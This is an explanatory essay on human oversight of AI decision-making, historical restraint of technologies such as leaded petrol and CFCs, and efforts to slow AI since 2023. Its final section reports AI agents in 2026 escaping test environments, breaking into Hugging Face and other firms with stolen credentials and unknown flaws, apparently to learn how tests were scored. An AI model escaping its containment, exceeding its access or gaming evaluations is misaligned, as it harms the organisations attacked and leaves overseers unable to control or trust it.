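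Users deferred most on personal questions, which involve value judgements, as much of a leader's work does. But how people treat advice about a partner is weak evidence of how a board would treat advice about a depot. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which was studying its own product, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their method looks at one conversation at a time, so it can't detect a skill that fades over months.

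Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who rely on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars but still choose where to go. The skills that matter for oversight are those needed to notice a bad decision and make a better one.

Using AI may have made some doctors worse at finding precancerous growths without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect these growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose some of their skill, they would also be worse at noticing when the AI misses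 a growth.

### Reviewing AI's work at a software company

The clearest workplace evidence comes from a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from before and after the order. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it is added. The company took until the tenth month to reach its target, by which time it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

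Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half.

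People still reviewed more changes than before. If these percentages start from the same baseline as the growth in volume, the number of changes with a human review more than doubled, while the number without one rose about ninefold. The share reviewed by people fell mainly because the work grew faster than reviewers could keep up. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes, so the reviewers seem to have been more overloaded than careless.

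The company may have made a sensible choice. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. These measures would miss a security flaw that nobody had found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The study by He and colleagues covered a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may have had different results.

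Public software projects show some of the same strain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. Skipping review lets a project avoid the extra work that AI-generated code can require. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

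The software company was still delegating, because its engineers could have insisted on reading every change. They could keep that option only while enough of them still understood the code.

### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it significantly affects them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions the law authorises. Courts have been sceptical that an employer can escape the rule by having someone click a button. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts. That December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly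 on it.

California has tried to address the same weakness in a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, from July 2027 employers won't be able to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. They can't use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law doesn't define "primarily", so the courts will probably have to decide what it means.

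The law could affect many workplaces. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for automating management. But the law is narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. The earlier bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025) reported that Newsom said the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools.

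Even a conscientious reviewer might satisfy the law without catching a mistake. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads an employee's timecards and flags chronic absence. The reviewer checks the employee's file, which the software hadn't used, finds that the absences were protected leave, and rejects the result. But the law lets reviewers corroborate a decision with either the data the software used or other relevant information, and a reviewer who checked only the timecards would confirm the absences without learning the reason for them.

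Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They will not cover purely military systems or a chief executive's use of AI to decide which depot to close.

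Company law mainly restricts who can hold a top post, not how they make decisions. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be human. Germany requires the same of members of a company's management board, and British companies must have at least one human director. Delaware's rule would prevent a company there from appointing an AI system as a voting director, as Kazakhstan's wealth fund did, but none of these rules would stop Amsel from signing whatever her software recommended.

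Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, and an Ohio legislator introduced a bill in 2025 that would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors or officers. Laws like these make it harder for owners to shift blame to a machine, but they may do less to prevent a machine from taking control. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by contract to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw as its last member. The company would be the legal person, so the program wouldn't need to be one. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

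### The case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight lets agencies adopt software they couldn't otherwise defend and, when it causes harm, blame the employee who was supposed to be watching.

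In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it was accurate, the doctors' sign-off gave patients almost no protection but made each refusal look like a medical judgement.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure a "moral crumple zone". *The Machine Answers, The Human Is Blamed*, by onepercentrule, applies her idea to an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the car and intervene, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charges. The essay suggests that cognitive surrender explains the driver's failure, but this goes beyond the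 evidence. Shaw and Nave's participants were solving puzzles, whereas the driver had to stay alert in a car that rarely required her to act, and investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

Whether human oversight increases harm depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an agency's clerks make 20 harmful decisions an hour, and software would make 30, of which human reviewers would catch three. If the agency would have bought the software anyway, requiring reviewers reduces harmful decisions from 30 to 27 an hour. If it bought the software only because the reviewers made it seem safe, the requirement raises them from 20 to 27. Green's survey of policies can't show which case is more common.

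He still wants people to supervise the software. Before agencies adopt a system, he wants them to show that it suits the task and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan. They would then submit this case for public approval. People would still have to judge the system, but they could spend months on it instead of a minute on each of its decisions. The approach works less well for a system that changes every few weeks, because each new version might need a new review.

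Another reply to Green is that people's ability to oversee AI can improve. Shaw and Nave's participants became better at it with feedback and pay, and the cadets made fewer errors than the public. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face wants organisations to keep people involved at set stages of the work, and she would also change the design of the software. She told CBS News that technology companies try to make everything "frictionless", and that "strategic friction" can draw people's attention to problems they would otherwise overlook. At Tarn, the software could hide its recommendation until a manager had written down her own. She would then have to form a judgement before she could defer to the software, and she would get some practice.

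In an experiment published in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Customers would therefore press companies that sell such software to remove these steps.

Mitchell's proposal is a good answer to Green's claim that people can't oversee AI, but not to his claim that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. A carefully designed pause could make a bad system look even more acceptable. Even with friction, an organisation still has to answer Green's question of whether it should use the system at all.

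### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time for each decision, even if that means seeing fewer of them. Suppose Tarn's reviewer has an hour. If she spends one minute on each of the 60 riskiest decisions, 20 of which are harmful, and recognises 30% of the harmful ones, she catches six. If she spends six minutes on each of the ten riskiest, eight of which are harmful, and recognises 90% of the harmful ones, she catches about seven. A target for the number of decisions reviewed would push her towards the worse method.

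She also needs information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. If the software supplies the data, the summary and the list of alternatives, she can only check whether they are consistent with one another. Talking to a tired driver might tell her more than another hour with the shift records. Amsel, too, can judge a briefing much better if she sometimes visits the depot it describes.

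To stay skilled, the reviewer has to keep doing some of the work herself and find out when she is wrong. Tarn can't wait for her to learn from real accidents, but it could slip decisions it knows to be harmful into her queue. Airport security software similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. If she caught only two of every ten planted decisions, Tarn could put little trust in her approval.

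She needs the authority to stop a decision before it takes effect. She must also be able to order a change to the software, or she may correct the same mistake every day. Tarn also needs a fallback, such as dispatchers who can plan the routes by hand. If stopping the software would halt every lorry, she will hesitate to do it even when she has good reason.

Finally, Tarn's reviewer must be able to say no without being punished. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, decided that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. He was right, but his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly. The reviewer would be wrong much more often than she was right, so the company would have to judge her by the harm her objections prevented and the losses they caused, and tell her this before her first objection.

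## What history shows about restraining technologies

To keep people in charge of AI, whole societies may have to give up some profitable uses of it, in addition to having reviewers who can refuse individual decisions. Technological determinists expect societies to fail at this, especially once they depend on AI. The historical evidence for this view is mixed, since societies have given up products that almost everyone used but failed to stop others that hardly anyone needed yet.

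### Two attempts to stop leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that adding a few grams of a lead compound to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel burns unevenly and wastes power. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes private warnings from scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The US Public Health Service asked whether the fuel might endanger the public. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research, replied that the company had considered this seriously but had no experimental data, and the fuel went on sale in February 1923.

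In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at a New Jersey refinery began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five of them died within a week. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson later put deaths across the industry at 11 to 15. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925.

Stopping for good would have been easy at that point. In 27 months the company had sold about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol, or roughly 2% of what American drivers used. That percentage is based on Midgley's calculation that a fifth of the American market, at a profit of 3 cents a gallon, would bring in $36 million a year, which implies a total market of 6 billion gallons a year. Petrol mixed with 10–20% alcohol prevented knocking just as well, and Midgley had discussed such fuels in a 1922 paper. In April 1925 he nevertheless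 told the American Chemical Society that lead was the only material available.

The Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, had no power to ban leaded petrol. Henderson pointed out that the law would have protected the public if petrol had been a food. A committee studied the fuel's risks for about seven months. Its report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), found "no good grounds" for a ban. It warned that leaded petrol might prove more dangerous if its use became widespread, and asked the government to keep investigating. But independent research stalled for about 40 years. The lead industry paid for its own research, led by Robert Kehoe, who was also medical director of the company that sold the additive.

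The second attempt came in the 1970s, when about 90% of American petrol contained lead. The geochemist Clair Patterson had reported in 1965 that the air of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency power over fuel additives. General Motors had sold its share of the lead business in 1962, and carmakers now also wanted unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet new pollution limits.

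The United States had largely phased out leaded petrol by 1986, but other countries took much longer. According to the UN Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used it in 2002, and the last service stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021. The programme cites an estimate that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

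The United States failed to restrict leaded petrol when lead was in 2% of its petrol and succeeded when it was in 90%, so dependence on lead can't explain the difference. By the second attempt, a regulator had the power to act, independent scientists had measured the harm, and some of the largest companies involved had come to support restrictions.

### Ozone and fossil fuels

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but worldwide limits came only after 1985, when British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each spring.

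In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production of the main CFCs. They later agreed to end it by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Production of the chemicals the treaty controls has since fallen by about 99%.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, resisted regulation until 1986 and then supported international limits. It had worked on substitutes, which cost more to make and would sell much better if nobody could offer CFCs. Countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade in CFCs with its members, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Cheating could also be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government took action.

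Fossil fuels are the best evidence for the determinists. When governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, the world emitted about 22.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) reports a projection of 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, about 70% more than in 1992. That is 0.4% less than in 2025, and at that rate halving emissions would take more than 170 years. Earlier small falls in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009 all proved temporary.

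Even the fall in fossil fuel emissions is uncertain. We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% drop to a 0.6% rise, and quotes the study's coordinator, who attributes about half of the decline to the war in Iran and the crisis in the Middle East. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026) adds that total emissions will still rise once deforestation and other land-use changes are included.

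Some countries have done better. Between 2016 and 2025, 40 countries cut their fossil emissions significantly while their economies grew, compared with 22 in the previous decade. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the extra emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. Governments had spent decades asking people to use less fossil fuel, but they began to make progress only as replacements became cheap.

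Some societies also restrained nuclear power, an alternative to coal and gas. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay by a researcher who has studied several cases of restraint, claims that the United States built no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023, and blames regulation that made them uneconomical. The claim about construction is roughly right for plants ordered after 1978, but dozens that were already on order opened in the 1980s and 1990s. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity also discouraged new orders. China has meanwhile built more than 50 reactors. Where countries used coal or gas instead, restraining nuclear power prolonged their dependence on fossil fuels.

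### Weapons that rivals might want

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. By one count, between 31 and 38 states have pursued nuclear weapons or considered doing so. If that count includes the present nine, more than 70% of those states ended up without nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

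Kennedy's forecast of how many countries would have nuclear weapons was a warning about what would happen if governments did nothing. Governments took many steps to prevent it, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the warning may have helped to limit the spread. Inspectors can look for the large plants that enrich uranium, and seismometers detect underground tests. But detection didn't stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from building the bomb, and the states that already had it kept it. Those states have cut their combined arsenals from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, which is still enough to destroy any country.

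In 1946 the United States offered to place nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what researchers have learned from this period, including that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail.

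Many states that decided against nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection, so they are poor evidence that a country can safely hold back alone. Sweden is a better test. It abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s and stayed rich and independent near a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, and it didn't join an alliance until 2024. Even so, Swedish planners quietly counted on Western help in a war. Determinists can also point to Ukraine, which agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory and lost Crimea to Russia 20 years later. But Ukraine never fully controlled those warheads, so it isn't clear that keeping them would have protected it.

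Countries can secretly break a ban on a technology if nobody can check compliance, as happened with biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the convention banning them opened for signature in 1972. The convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

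Most other members seem to have kept their promise, and no government now openly has a biological weapons programme. But they may not have given up much. Germs spread unpredictably, can infect the attacker's own troops, and take days to work. The United States also had nuclear weapons, which deterred attack more reliably.

### Guns in Japan and human cloning

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in great numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan's later turn away from guns was unique. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in the early 1600s, its government confined gun-making to licensed smiths and ordered fewer and fewer weapons. The samurai went back to their swords, and Japan did without modern firearms until American warships arrived in 1853.

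Later historians have found that Japan had many more guns than this story suggests. David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that villagers kept large numbers of them to protect crops from deer and boar. The government restricted who could own guns and what they could do with them, but it did not give them up, and it kept its own arsenals.

The timing fits Dafoe's theory that competition forces societies to adopt useful weapons. Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1850s. Its government had few foreign enemies and good reason to keep guns away from domestic ones. Once foreign warships could threaten its ports, Japan bought and copied modern weapons within a few years.

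Human reproductive cloning has been easier to restrain. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Few people would gain from it, because infertile couples have other ways to have children and early clones would face serious medical risks. It would also give governments no quick military advantage, because cloned soldiers would take about 20 years to grow up.

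### What separates the successes from the failures

The table lists the two attempts to stop leaded petrol separately because they had opposite results.

| Case | Who gained by defecting | Could others see cheating? | Was there a substitute? | Dependence when restraint was tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1920s | The additive's makers | Yes, it was on open sale | Yes, though the makers denied it | Shallow: about 2% of American petrol | Failed |
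| Leaded petrol, from the 1970s | Lead companies and some refiners | Yes | Yes | Deep: about 90% of American petrol | Road use ended in 2021 |
| Fossil fuels, from 1992 | Almost any country or firm that wanted cheap energy | Mostly, from fuel statistics | Poor at first, good for many uses now | Very deep | Emissions about 70% higher |
| CFCs, from 1987 | Producers who ignored the treaty | Yes, from air samples | Yes, within a few years | Fairly deep | Almost eliminated |
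| Nuclear weapons, from the 1960s | States with dangerous rivals | Often | An ally's protection, for some | Deep in states that had them, slight elsewhere | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | A state planning a secret attack | Rarely | Yes, other weapons | Shallow | Most states comply; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Firearms in Japan, from the 1600s | Rebels and rival lords | Often, because smiths needed licences | Swords were enough in peacetime | Deep in wartime, shallow in peace | Limited until the 1850s |
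| Human cloning, from 1997 | A few clinics and would-be parents | Not always | Yes, other fertility treatment | None | No confirmed case |

How much a society depends on a technology is a poor predictor of whether it will restrain it. Societies abandoned CFCs and leaded petrol when both were in everyday use. They could do so because drivers depended on smooth-running engines and households on cold food, rather than on lead or CFCs themselves. It is therefore too strong to say that societies fail to restrain what they depend on, because although they rarely give up the benefit, they can change how they get it.

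Restraining a technology seems close to impossible without a substitute, but having one isn't enough, since alcohol blends were available as an alternative to leaded petrol in 1925. Visible cheating isn't enough either, because somebody must be able and willing to act on it. Anyone could see leaded petrol on sale, and countries publish how much coal they burn.

Among products in everyday use, restraint went furthest where powerful companies no longer stood to lose from it. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and General Motors no longer owned a share of the business that made lead additives for gasoline. By contrast, a country that cuts its fossil fuel emissions still pays most of the cost and gets only a small part of the benefit.

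The table covers eight famous examples, and its entries are judgements. Other cases, such as landmines or genetically modified crops, might show a different pattern. The factors also affect one another. DuPont worked harder on substitutes when it expected regulation, so a substitute can be a result of restraint as well as a cause.

### Delay, limitation and abandonment

People who disagree about whether societies have restrained technologies often define success differently. Restraint can delay a technology, limit who uses it and for what, or lead people to abandon it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that powerful technologies nearly always spread in the end. One of his examples is the Ottoman Empire, which did not allow Muslims to print books in Turkish until 1727. He counts this as a failure of containment because printing eventually spread.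 Someone who cares about delay could count it as a success that lasted more than 250 years, although the delay did little to benefit Ottoman readers.

People also disagree about whether efforts to restrain nuclear weapons have succeeded. A campaigner for disarmament may call them a failure because nobody has abolished the weapons, but Kennedy, who hoped to limit their spread, might have been delighted with nine nuclear states. After almost 30 years, human cloning appears to have been abandoned, but if a clinic succeeded next year, it would turn out to have been only delayed.

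The same confusion affects arguments about AI. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) uses "slowing down" to mean anything from a fall in funding to a halt on certain kinds of work until researchers are confident that it is safe. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, objected that her examples were very different from one another. Buying fewer computers, moving researchers into safety work and restricting how companies deploy a finished system may all be good ideas, but success with one is little evidence that another would work.

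Limiting what AI systems may decide is the most important restraint on AI leaders. A society could let AI systems write every briefing at Tarn Freight and still forbid them to dismiss a driver. Delaying their adoption could also help. Societies seldom abandon useful technologies, but this is weaker evidence against limits and delays, because neither requires anyone to abandon AI.

### The refusals nobody remembers

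Any count of successes and failures in restraining technologies has a selection problem, because people remember the technologies that spread, which they can see. Edward Teller, a designer of the American hydrogen bomb, also proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it, so few people know it was ever a possibility.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI governance, thinks historians undercount cases of technological restraint and, when they do notice one, tend to assume the technology would never have worked. His examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive dust as a weapon and a Soviet plan for a national computer network. In a later discussion, he said his longer list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

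Some technologies that seem to have been deliberately restrained were abandoned at least partly for practical reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect their crews, and long-range missiles made them unnecessary. Maas suggests that American drivers gave up electric cars in the early 1900s partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further. He accepts that costs and doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases. His list also includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but Howell's work makes that claim hard to defend.

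The two errors bias the count in opposite directions. Suppose people seriously considered 200 technologies and built 100 of them. Of the 100 they dropped, 60 would have been useless and 40 would have been profitable but seemed too dangerous. The true rate of restraint among the worthwhile technologies is 40 out of 140, or 29%. If historians have records of only 20 of the dropped technologies and credit them all to restraint, they get 20 out of 120, or 17%. If they have records of 80, they get 80 out of 180, or 44%. Nobody can tell whether a count is too high or too low without knowing how many refusals are missing from the record and how many of the recorded ones meant giving up something worthwhile.

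AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases of technological restraint in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project includes only cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. It excludes, for example, a company's decision to drop a product because it would lose money.

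Few cases have been through this test. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, lists three that the group had investigated:

- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight. The group estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power in some countries, at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
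- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the case of Covid-19.

CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons appear only as plausible cases that it had not investigated.

The figures overstate the temptation in some cases. Most of the benefit of geoengineering would go to people outside the country that paid for it, so no single government is turning down trillions of dollars. Restraint can also be a mistake. If the estimates are right, caution about vaccine trials led to at least 100,000 deaths. In a similar example from Grace, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

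Grace mainly argues that economic pressure is weaker than determinists suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay is good evidence that valuable technologies can go undeveloped for years, but it isn't evidence of restraint, because nobody decided to hold penicillin back, and companies and governments moved quickly once researchers had shown that it worked.

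The lists therefore show that societies don't build every profitable technology, but not how often a society that wants to refuse one succeeds. When Maas posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, he wrote that his cases needed further work and that he did not yet think restraint was warranted for AI.

### Where AI fits

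AI differs from many of the technologies that societies have restrained. Maas observes that restraint was easier when development was long and uncertain, produced nothing profitable along the way, and was controlled by one institution. AI developers, by contrast, can sell each new model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for building the capacity to halt dangerous AI, finds no perfect historical precedent for it.

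*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a ban on superintelligence isn't necessarily against a country's own interest, though it finds little room for one at present. Opponents of a ban usually assume that any country would benefit by building superintelligence while others held back, but that depends on the chance of losing control of it. Suppose that superintelligence would be worth 100 units to a country that built it and kept control of it, and that losing control would do that country 900 units of harm. Building it makes sense only if the chance of losing control is below 10%. If two governments agreed on those values but one put the chance at 5% and the other at 20%, only the first would build it.

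Ordinary handovers of authority are harder to restrain in this respect. If Tarn lets software run the company, Tarn gets the savings, while everybody else bears most of the harm of living in a society where people no longer decide. Leaded petrol divided gains and harm in the same way. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* replies that governments don't know whether AI will deliver the gains its developers promise, and have heard similar promises about other technologies. That doubt makes restraint easier, but it shrinks whenever a competitor visibly profits from AI.

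Whether others could detect cheating depends on what the rule forbids. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the necessary chips. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years and two in ten. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* expects this decline to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. Both could be right, since the trend comes from a period of heavy investment.

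A rule that people must keep authority would be much harder to check than a limit on chips. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but can't easily tell whether a leader weighed an AI's recommendation or merely signed it. The ban on biological weapons has a similar problem, because the forbidden activity looks like a permitted one.

The obvious substitute for an AI leader is a human leader who uses AI. The human would be a handicap in Dean Ball's imaginary company, but not in most fields if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The substitute can also cost a little more. The replacements for CFCs did, and companies adopted them because their competitors had to do the same.

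Society still depends little on AI leaders, because people run almost every company and government. It depends more on AI as a tool, and that dependence is growing. The two may be hard to separate if Tarn loses the staff who could manage without the software. This is a little like the situation with leaded petrol in 1925, in that there are public warnings, available alternatives and companies that expect large profits.

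Regulators may also have less time to act on AI than they had with other technologies. One reader of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* objected that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, whereas a nuclear plant takes much longer to pay for itself. Governments were able to tighten the rules on nuclear power before most of the planned plants were built. Within a few years, AI regulators could face Collingridge's dilemma, in which evidence of harm arrives when the technology is already hard to change.

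## Whether warnings have slowed AI since 2023

Some people tried to slow AI before society depended on it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of a race to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. It called for governments to impose a pause if developers didn't quickly agree to one that outsiders could verify. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

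After an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, no leading developer announced a pause and no government imposed one. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't start for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter. OpenAI released nothing more powerful than GPT-4 during those six months, so it could have appeared to be complying. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and released it in December.

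The letter may have had more effect on politicians. Later that year President Joe Biden ordered developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT's popularity might have led to both anyway, and neither limited how fast companies could develop AI. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

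Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023: it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Like Kaczynski's cautious king, a developer that stops alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. But a promise with this exception doesn't apply in a close race, when people would most need it.

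By June Anthropic was saying that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Anthropic wanted the leading developers to take part in any pause and to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine.

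### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its own AI was responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack's main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

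Other developers then disclosed similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a break-in by its Muse model on 5 August. Google admitted on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

The first pauses came within weeks. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks.

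OpenAI soon paused again after an agent in a training run got past its internet controls on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. The company stopped training its most capable models, blocked their internet access and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. The agents found several, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted 11 days at most. OpenAI kept selling new products during the pause, and on 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it described as having "near-Astra intelligence".

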